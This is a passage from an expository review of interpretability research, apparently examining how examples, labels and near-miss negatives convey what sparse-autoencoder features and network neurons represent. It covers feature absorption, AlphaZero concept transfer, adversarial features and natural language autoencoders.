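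With ten texts per feature, chance also affects the scores. If each text is an independent trial, a feature that activates on 70 percent of suitable texts will score half or less about 15 percent of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore have scored low by chance. Such a feature would be very unlikely to score a fifth or less, so the 23 are stronger evidence.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared the failed ones with real examples. The judges saw the 62 failed texts along with 24 real examples and 16 texts written for other features, without knowing which was which. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from real examples, close to the 83 percent for the real examples, and called only one failed text "unrelated". At least one judge was also one of the researchers, but this should matter little because the judging was blind.

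Some failures may occur because the word appears too early in the text. In about 30 percent of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that should have activated the feature, and texts with short openings failed more often. Eight of the interpretable features activated on none of their new texts, and Tian and colleagues think short openings may explain three of these. If so, those three features may respond to the right words but need more context than the new texts provided.

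### A living room in French

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features could detect the phrase "living room". One feature, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", separated English sentences with the phrase from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

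One could say that the feature fails on French, or that it responds to the English words rather than to living rooms. Both descriptions predict the same activations, so the feature's extension is the same either way. Only the reader has made a mistake, by expecting the feature to respond to French examples as it does to English ones. Calling the feature faulty requires a reason to think it was meant to cover more. For SAE features, that reason can come from the model the SAE is supposed to describe.

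### Why a feature for words in S ignores "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a case in Gemma 2 2B. A feature in one of its SAEs appears to activate on words that begin with S, but it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell "short". A different feature activates on that word. The researchers call this *feature absorption* because the feature for "short" has absorbed the information that the word begins with S.

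Absorption follows from the way researchers train SAEs. An SAE has to reproduce the model's internal state, but training also penalises it for using many features or large activations. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" as a direction s and "is the word *short*" as a direction t, where s and t have length 1 and are at right angles. Its internal state on "short" is then s + t. An SAE can reproduce this state in two ways:

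- with separate features for s and t: 1 × s + 1 × t, for a total activation of 2
- with one combined feature: √2 × (s + t)/√2, for a total activation of about 1.41

Both options reproduce the state exactly, but fewer features are active when the SAE uses the combined one. The SAE still needs a feature for s because other words begin with S, but it learns to leave that feature inactive on "short", where it would count the same information twice.

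Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training penalty in a simple setting. They also demonstrated absorption by training an SAE with four features on artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction appeared only with another, as "short" appears only with "begins with S", the feature for the more general direction stopped activating whenever the specific one was present.

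They then checked that the same thing was happening in Gemma by asking the model for the first letter of "short" and switching off one SAE feature at a time. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. Once they had removed the "begins with S" direction from that feature, switching it off no longer had much effect. The feature contains only about a fifth as much of this direction as the main S feature, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount.

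This evidence makes "short" different from the French living room. The model treats "short" as a word that begins with S, but the SAE represents this with a different feature from the one that seems to stand for S. So it is reasonable to say that the S feature misses a case, and not just that the reader expected too much of it.

The feature follows the rule "begins with S, except for *short*", which has the same form as Kripke's "quus". Kripke's sceptic didn't have to explain why anyone would mean "quus", but here the training penalty explains the exception. The penalty favours such an exception whenever a specific concept always comes with a more general one, so a general feature may have many exceptions, which Chanin and colleagues describe as seemingly arbitrary.

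Examples of S words, whether strong or weak, are unlikely to reveal the exception. If "short" makes up one in 200 of the S words in a collection of text, a random sample of 40 S words would not include it about 82 percent of the time, so its absence means very little. Even a reader looking for "short" would need about 600 examples before the chance of missing it by luck fell below 5 percent, whereas one near-miss negative would be enough to show the exception.

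Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in total. They probably underestimated how often it occurs, since they counted only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly took its place. But they tested only first letters, and the rate may be lower for other concepts. Spelling is an extreme case because almost any feature for a particular word could absorb the word's first letter. They worry most about features that someone might use to detect deception or bias. If a particular kind of deception had its own feature, the general deception feature might stay inactive when that kind occurred.

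### Why larger SAEs have more gaps

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger. For SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline remained when they adjusted for how often features activate. They also saw it in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including one meant to avoid problems with size.

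Absorption is a likely cause of the decline in sensitivity. A larger SAE has room for more features as specific as "short", and each of them can activate in place of a general feature. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs and in those that use fewer features at a time, and Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same two conditions. But nobody has measured how much of the decline comes from absorption.

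Another possible cause is *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words beginning with capital L and lowercase l. The examples for capital L included "LIFT", "LF-Net" and "Louise". A language model that took these as words beginning with L in either case might write a sentence containing "ladder", which would not activate the feature. The sensitivity test would count this as a failure, although the feature is following a narrower rule than the examples suggested, with no odd exceptions.

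The comparison between sizes isn't perfectly even, because the filters removed 51 percent of the features from the smaller SAEs and 79 percent from the largest. Tian and colleagues still found the decline when they tried other cut-offs for the shortened examples. They also note that larger SAEs tend to score better on interpretability. As SAEs grow, a feature's examples can therefore become easier to summarise while the summary predicts less reliably when the feature will activate.

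## Can examples convey a concept that has no human word?

Nearly all the features described so far have a theme that someone could put into words, even if slightly wrong ones. Examples would matter more for a concept that people lack altogether, because no existing label could replace them. The best-known attempt to teach such concepts used chess positions from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters without describing the concepts in words. They argue that describing a new concept in ordinary language would make it resemble old ones, since words are tied to ideas people already have.

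### Finding a concept in lines of play

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior lines. Schut and colleagues assume that there is usually a reason the preferred line is better, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they call a concept vector. If the preferred line is better because it makes White's pieces more active, for instance, the activations in that direction should be higher along that line than along an inferior one.

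Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior line. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Minimising this sum keeps most entries at zero, so the vector uses few neurons. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with activations (0.6, 0.9) on the preferred line and (0.7, 0.2) on the inferior one. The vector (0, 1) would satisfy the condition, because 0.9 is greater than 0.2, but (1, 0) would not. Written this way, a vector of zeros also qualifies, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.

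The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They also compare the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off from it after one or more moves. These lines resemble near-miss negatives because they start the same way as the preferred line, and including them leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. The two versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the weaker.

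Once Schut and colleagues have a vector, they look for other positions whose preferred and inferior lines satisfy the same inequalities. These positions, called prototypes, are the concept's examples. In one prototype, most players would continue an attack on the Black king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels are oversimplifications.

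### Which concepts can another network learn?

Many vectors found this way are useless, because they fit only one position or represent something people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept from its prototypes. This network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that played chess competently but chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move choices on some prototypes, then tested it on others.

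Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so a control group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved faster on that concept than the control group did. They also improved more on random positions, so the students learned some general chess skill from the prototypes as well as the concept.

This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A test of novelty then removed 27.1 percent of the rest, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both. For the novelty test, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. They extracted the main directions of activity for each set, uʰ for the human games and uᵃ for AlphaZero's, and calculated

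novelty(v) = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

with both sums running over the same number of directions, k. Each term measures how much of v remains unexplained after the best possible combination of directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games explain the concept better than human games do, and the researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

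The two filters provide weaker evidence about people than about networks. The student network shared AlphaZero's design and much of its training, so it probably grouped positions in similar ways, which a human pupil might not. The novelty test compares only games, so it can't distinguish a plan nobody had thought of from one that grandmasters knew but found too risky to play.

### Four grandmasters

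The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's lines of play for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last round, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
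|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44 percent. That fits 7 of 16 and would make the total after the lesson 24 of 52. In that version, a correct move did not count if the player's reasoning was wrong, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the gain.

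Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with the results for individual concepts. With eight gains, three ties and two losses producing a net gain of eleven puzzles, it can't be below about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

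Schut and colleagues use two chess positions to illustrate a concept on which one player improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In the first position, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one continuation this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In the second position, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice right in front of White's own king. The player missed both ideas at first, and called the second plan "not natural" after studying it.

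The researchers suggest that the concept uses short-term threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages. They concede that it may be unclear exactly what the two positions have in common. The improvement is also weak evidence that the player learned the concept. A player with a constant 25 percent chance of solving each puzzle would go from none of four to at least two of four about 8 percent of the time, so one such jump among thirteen concepts would be unsurprising.

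The players may have learned nothing about the five concepts on which they didn't improve, or the second set of puzzles may have been harder. The researchers also mention overthinking. Four puzzles per round are too few to distinguish these explanations.

### Did they learn AlphaZero's concepts?

The student networks had a comparison group trained on random positions, but Schut and colleagues report none for the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, although they think such experienced players would be less susceptible to this. A grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions might have improved just as much. Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could also have tested players on concepts that only another player had studied, where an equal improvement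 would have meant that the gain was general.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess's blog, raises another doubt. Grandmasters often recognise an idea but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. In the bishop puzzle, the players may have known the idea of provoking a weakness but calculated less well than AlphaZero. White is better with Black's pawn on h6 and much worse with it on h7, and seeing this requires calculating several moves ahead. The players' ability to calculate can't have improved much during the study, so weaker calculation explains the early failures better than the later gains. But priming could again explain the gains, because players who have just seen AlphaZero's strange moves succeed may spend longer calculating strange moves.

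The lesson also gave the players much more information than a page of examples gives someone studying a feature. Each line of play showed what a move was for, and players who had already chosen a different move could compare the two. Grandmasters have also spent years learning which details of a position matter. But the players didn't know which puzzles belonged together, so they had to group the puzzles as well as work out what each group had in common.

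Solving more puzzles doesn't show that a player knows when a concept applies. Every puzzle in the final round was an example of one of the concepts being taught, so a player who had learned only to "consider quiet moves with long-term benefits" could have done well. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter test for superhuman chess concepts, in which a person predicts whether a concept is present in a new position. AlphaZero's concepts would suit this test, because the inequalities determine whether a concept is present in any position. Including positions that narrowly fail the inequalities would show whether a player had learned AlphaZero's concept or a broader human one.

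There is some independent evidence that chess networks depart from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy. This makes it more plausible that chess networks contain unfamiliar concepts that people could learn, though a layer that encodes human concepts poorly does not necessarily contain any.

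### Learning from a machine without being told

A larger experiment had the comparison group that the chess study lacked. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of linked nodes, where each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely found it, because they avoided the losses.

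The researchers arranged participants into 30 populations of five generations. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the strategy by trial and error. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation, watched that player's moves and copied them before solving new networks themselves. They received no written explanation.

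In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, people in every later generation used the strategy. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it. So people learned the strategy from the machines' demonstrations and could pass it on by example. Since every network was new, they couldn't have succeeded just by memorising moves.

In the populations that started with machines, about 30 to 50 percent of the people in each generation mentioned accepting losses when Brinkmann and colleagues asked them to describe their approach. The strategy is therefore easy to put into words, even though people seldom thought of it on their own. The experiment supports the claim that examples can convey something people would not have discovered, which is weaker than the claim that examples can convey something people cannot put into words.

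The learners in one medical imaging study had no words for the pattern they learned. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, taught people without medical training to detect certain signs of cancer in mammograms. They saw only the images and learned after each answer whether it was right. Their performance became significantly better than chance, and their eye movements changed too. Like the child who learns "slab" by training, they learned the pattern from correction and from positive and negative examples.

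### When people see nothing in common

Sometimes experts look at the examples and find no pattern. Neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists had never learned to do. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 26 ophthalmologists tested on this task did no better than chance or than non-experts.

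The researchers trained a network on the task and used visualisations of how it reached its answers to identify 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Measurements supported nine of these on 100 new images and five on a further 400. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more nodes and more branches, more vessel coverage in one quadrant of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. After a brief training session on these features, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations.

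A pattern that experts can't see may therefore still have a description in ordinary words. The researchers found this description by measuring the images before they taught people to see the differences. The study doesn't show whether the ophthalmologists could have learned from labelled photographs alone, as Hegdé's volunteers did. The measurements also don't prove that the network relied on the same five differences, because the researchers measured the eyes and not the network.

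Other patterns may be invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that such alterations can exploit patterns that are highly predictive in ordinary images but incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. It suggests that people may miss these patterns because our eyesight is too coarse, or because we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image.

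*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two training sets that show different ways examples can fail to convey a concept to a person. The researchers altered each image until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. In one set, they chose the wrong class at random, so the images labelled "cat" might include altered dogs, ships and lorries, and a person would see nothing in common among them. In the other set, the original class determined the wrong one, so every image labelled "cat" might be an altered dog. A person would confidently conclude that "cat" means dog, while a network could still learn from a pattern invisible to people that helped it recognise real cats.

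*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial images contain no such pattern and only exploit errors in where a network draws the boundary between classes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people were given a choice of labels and correctly guessed which one a computer would assign for most of the adversarial images they saw.

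If a feature responded to a pattern that people cannot see, its examples might look the same to a reader as those of a feature with no pattern. Training a second network on the examples could distinguish the two cases, as the student network did for AlphaZero's concepts, but the reader still could not recognise the pattern.

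## What do words add to examples, and examples to words?

When people can recognise what a feature's examples share, a researcher can convey the feature with a label, examples or both. A label can specify one shared property without the others. Photographs of grass near animals may also show daylight and farmland, but the phrase "grass near animals" leaves those out. A label can also state an exception, as in "words that begin with S, except *short*", whereas someone could read hundreds of S words without noticing that "short" was missing. Labels also apply to inputs that nobody has collected. "Units of weight" covers an obsolete unit that appears nowhere in the data, while a reader of examples has to guess whether the pattern includes it.

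Labels are also easy to search. Paulo and colleagues use this to score them, treating each label as a search query and measuring how well it retrieves the texts that activate the feature. This costs about $50 for 100,000 features. The scores are only a rough guide to a label's quality, since their correlation with people's ratings was 0.32. The correlation was 0.69 for a test in which a language model checks whether the right tokens are highlighted.

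Words can also be combined, which helps with features that respond to several things. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore such mixtures. They write each label as a list of separate components and refine it repeatedly, exploring alternatives in a tree. They found that both changes improved the labels. The label for the neuron that was active on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text could have four components, while someone with only the examples would first have to sort them into four groups.

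### What a phrase leaves out

A short phrase can lose details that the examples show. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but whose automatic label was about third-person singular verbs. New texts that a language model wrote to fit the label did not activate the feature. Another feature had a label about web development instructions but responds to code in the programming language Dart. In both cases *SAEExplainer* produced a more specific label, so the missing details could be put into words.

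Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared words and examples directly in *From Activation to Intervention*, using SAE features of two image networks. For each feature, they found pairs of photographs that looked alike overall but activated it to very different degrees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had to choose the photograph with the higher activation, using either the feature's top examples or a one-sentence description it had written from those examples.

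The examples did better in all eight combinations of network and dataset. For one network's features on photographs of North American birds, accuracy was 66.3 percent with the examples and 62.8 percent with the description. The gap was 5.9 points for cars but only 0.6 on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Ordinary phrases may be precise enough to distinguish a dog from a boat, but not two birds with similar pale tails.

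In a smaller test on 200 of the bird features, the researchers varied the evidence shown to the model. Besides the top examples, the model could see photographs with low activation and versions of the top examples edited to weaken or strengthen the feature.

| Evidence | Turned into one sentence | Shown as images |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top examples and edited images | 64.7% | 65.4% |
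| Top and low-activation examples | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Each score comes from 1,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the first two rows show no clear difference. In the last row, the images score much higher. Gu and colleagues suggest that a concise sentence can hold only so much information. However, they asked for exactly one concise sentence, and a paragraph might have closed some of the gap. The judge was a language model, and the images might help people more or less than they helped the model.

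Gu and colleagues didn't test a label and examples together, but Tian and colleagues did, in the preliminary trials where adding an automatic label made new texts less likely to activate the feature. This may be because a label can be broader than the examples. If the examples all mention watermelon and the label is "fruit", the writer may produce a sentence about mangoes, which could fail to activate the feature.

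Tian and colleagues give no figures for this result, but it suggests that a reader may trust a bad label over good examples. The texts written without labels weren't just copies of real examples. Of these texts, 3.1 percent shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example they were compared with, slightly less than the 3.7 percent for pairs of real examples.

### The words that come with the examples

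Tests that replace labels with examples still use words. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the instructions for the top examples included "Infer the visual property consistently highlighted by the overlays." This instruction specifies that the examples share a visual property and where to look for it in each picture. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives similar instructions to a language model that judges text features, telling it to treat the marked words as the main evidence and the rest of the text as context.

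Highlighting is a kind of pointing, and how researchers do it affects accuracy. On 200 bird features, Gu and colleagues' model was right 67.0 percent of the time when coloured outlines surrounded the active regions, and 70.6 percent when a coloured overlay also showed how active each region was. The overlay needs an explanation too, so the instructions state that redder regions have higher activation.

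Words can also help a model find what the examples share. *BrainExplore* (2025) looked for patterns in recordings of human brain activity and collected the 16 images most strongly associated with each pattern. Models that could see images often failed to identify what several images had in common, so the researchers had one model write a detailed caption for each image. Another model read only the captions and suggested 3 to 12 properties that at least half the images might share. This made the comparison easier, but the second model could not find a property that the captions had left out.

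These practices fit Wittgenstein's view that pointing explains a word only if the listener knows what role the word has. The instruction "Infer the visual property" specifies the kind of thing being pointed to, much as "colour" does in "This colour is called sepia". But the practices only weakly support his view, because none of these experiments tested whether the examples would work without the instructions. The role could also be learned through training, as it was by the builder's assistant who learned to fetch a slab. The instructions are also far less specific than a label, because the reader still has to work out which visual property is meant.

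### Building a better example set

In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group, discussed a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" would be too broad for it, and "*stop* after *don't*" would be too narrow. If the ten strongest examples were all song lyrics urging someone not to stop, a reader who saw only those examples could not tell whether the feature responds to lyrics, to encouragement, to the word "stop" or to "don't stop". Five steps can narrow this down. The sentences here are invented, and their activations follow EleutherAI's description of the feature.

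The researcher first takes examples from several collections of text. An example from a forum might be "I don't stop for lunch", which is neither a lyric nor encouragement. This reduces the ambiguity about which aspect of the examples the feature responds to, especially when the misleading property comes from the collection itself, as it did when BERT's neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles.

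Then the researcher adds examples from every level of activation. If the feature responds more weakly after "won't", a sample might now include "The tap won't stop dripping". A reader who had expected only "don't" learns that the rule also covers "won't", so this step reduces the ambiguity of continuation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of a feature's activations, ranked by strength. Using both kinds makes sense because Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on top examples worked better for ruling out inactive texts but missed more weak activations.

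Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, made a more general case for unusual examples. They call typical examples *prototypes* and argue that these seldom give people an adequate picture of complex data. They add *criticisms*, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method relies on a standard statistical tool called a witness function:

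w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

Here k measures the similarity of two items, x₁ to xₙ are all the data, and z₁ to zₘ are the prototypes. A large positive w means x resembles much of the data but few of the prototypes. Suppose 30 of the feature's 100 activating texts contain "won't stop", and the rest contain "don't stop". Let k be 1 for two texts with the same phrase and 0 otherwise. If every prototype contains "don't stop", each "won't stop" text has w = 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, which makes it a good candidate for a criticism.

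*SAMOSA* (2025) reports that people in Kim and colleagues' pilot study classified items most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. A later human study, in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), did not find this benefit. With examples chosen by Kim and colleagues' method, people scored 53.2 percent with prototypes alone and 50.6 percent with three prototypes and three criticisms, a difference within the reported uncertainty of about 3.2 points. People scored 57.1 percent when researchers instead chose both kinds of example by how easily small changes to an image made the network misclassify it. Whether criticisms help may therefore depend on how researchers pick them.

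Criticisms still belong to the category, so the researcher adds near-miss negatives to show where it ends. "The bus will stop here" doesn't activate the feature, which rules out "stop" in general and reduces the ambiguity of continuation (how far the category extends). "Don't quit now" doesn't activate it either, which rules out the idea of not giving up and reduces the ambiguity of aspect (whether the feature responds to the word or its meaning).

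Researchers have several ways to find near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses texts on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi look for sentences that are similar to the ones being explained but don't activate the feature, and found that these were more effective at showing that a label was wrong. Both papers use near misses to test labels, but a researcher could also show them to a reader.

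In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) used near misses to label neurons in image networks. For each strongly activating image, they found the most similar image on which the neuron's activation was below its average. A model given both sets of images produced 529 different labels among 600, compared with 390 when given only the activating images. The labels produced from both sets also predicted activations better for all but one of the models tested, by over 18 percent in the best case.

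Bouanani and colleagues also use near misses to choose between labels. They represent every image and label as a vector of length 1 and subtract from an activating image x⁺ what it shares with its near miss x⁻:

v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻

The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much to subtract. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, but its top image shows a cat in a carton. In a simplified space with one dimension for cartons and one for cats, let the image be (0.6, 0.8). The label "cat" (0.8) then matches better than "carton" (0.6). If the near miss is a cat without a carton, at (0, 1), full subtraction gives (0.6, 0), and "carton" becomes the better match. In a real case, this method changed a label from "garden spider" to "spider web", and one of the images that most strongly activated the neuron showed a web with no spider.

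Subtraction can remove too much. One feature responded to elephants, and its near misses were other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed what elephants share with other animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ at 0.5, it chose "African elephant". A person shown the same photographs would probably not have made this mistake, so the subtraction is more to blame than the near misses.

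A near miss can mislead a person too if it tests only one part of the concept. If the only near misses are cats without cartons, a person might conclude that the neuron responds to cartons, when it might require both a cat and a carton. The set also needs a carton without a cat, just as the set for the units-in-recipes feature needed one negative for each requirement.

Negatives can help even when they aren't chosen to be close matches. When Gu and colleagues used the images with the lowest activation as negatives, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 73.0 percent on the bird features, but only from 74.7 to 76.9 percent on ImageNet. The negatives may have helped more with the bird features because any negative from a collection of bird photographs is at least another bird.

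The researcher then writes new inputs for cases that the data may not contain. For example, "I can't stop laughing" does not activate the feature, which contradicts the rule that it responds to "stop" after any negative word. New inputs therefore reduce the ambiguity about how the examples extend to new cases. Words help here because someone who can state two rival rules can write a sentence for which the rules give different predictions. *SAGE* (2025) automates this with a language model that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs inputs to test them and revises the explanations based on the activations. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, similarly test whether features that seem to represent reasoning really do.

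New inputs leave out whatever cases their writer doesn't think of. EleutherAI points out that a model given the broad label "stop" might write only sentences with "don't" and miss "won't". The earlier samples from real text help prevent this.

Finally, the researcher edits an activating input so that only one thing changes. Changing "The tap won't stop dripping" to "The tap will stop dripping" or "The tap won't quit dripping" switches the feature off, but changing the tap to an engine makes no difference. Natural near misses usually differ from the examples in several ways at once, so edits are the most precise way to narrow down which aspect of the examples the feature responds to. EleutherAI proposed swapping active words for synonyms and having a language model rewrite the surrounding text. It also ran a cruder test that placed a token that activates a feature among 19 random ones. If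 the feature stays active, it doesn't need any particular context. The "stop" feature would not stay active if "stop" were placed among random tokens.

Images are harder to edit this way. Gu and colleagues change the network's internal activity and then use another network to turn the result back into a picture. For one bird feature, the top and low-activation examples suggested pale tails, but the birds also differed in pose and in whether they were flying. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white, which suggested that the feature responds to colour. The edited pictures aren't fully reliable, because when the researchers ran such pictures back through the network, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time.

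After these steps, a reader could reasonably label the feature "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*". This phrase summarizes the feature better than any list of sentences, but nobody could have been confident of it from ten song lyrics. The one remaining ambiguity is whether the feature stands for two particular spellings or for the contracted forms of "do not" and "will not". No input can separate these coextensive concepts, because they are the same strings of letters.

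### Describing activity without examples

Some newer methods describe a model's internal activity without first collecting examples. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) amplifies a feature inside an image network and has a language model describe the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about internal activity. Examples can still enter through the training data. The side experiments in *Activation Oracles* used about 45,000 SAE features in total, with labels from the usual pipeline. They also trained a model to produce a feature's five strongest examples from its vector alone.

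*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) goes furthest in replacing examples with words. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of a language model. One copy receives the original model's internal state at a single token, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the internal state.

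The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the real internal state, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average state, and E is an average over many tokens. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. At first, the copies learn from summaries of the text leading up to each token, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The missing 20 to 40 percent might be information that is hard to put into words, or the two copies might just be imperfect.

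The copies could have learned a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions can also reveal what the model's output doesn't show. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian well before it produced any Russian words, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

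In another test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and converted both versions of the description back into numbers. Adding the difference to the model's internal state changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The descriptions' main weakness is their many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and so were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking them by other means. A set of examples contains only texts that activate the feature, but readers have to find the theme themselves.

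The method describes everything the model's internal state seems to represent at one token, whereas a label or example set is supposed to convey when a particular feature activates across all inputs. For example, a reader can't tell from a description that mentions measurement whether feature 1000 responds to "furlong".

Natural language autoencoders have not replaced features and their examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that SAEs have taught the company a great deal, though their output is hard to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the new method a complement to existing ones and use SAE features to check it. In one case, Opus 4.6 correctly gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and the researchers confirmed this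 by tracing the influence of a feature for numbers ending in 91. They note that people or language models usually interpret such features from their top examples.

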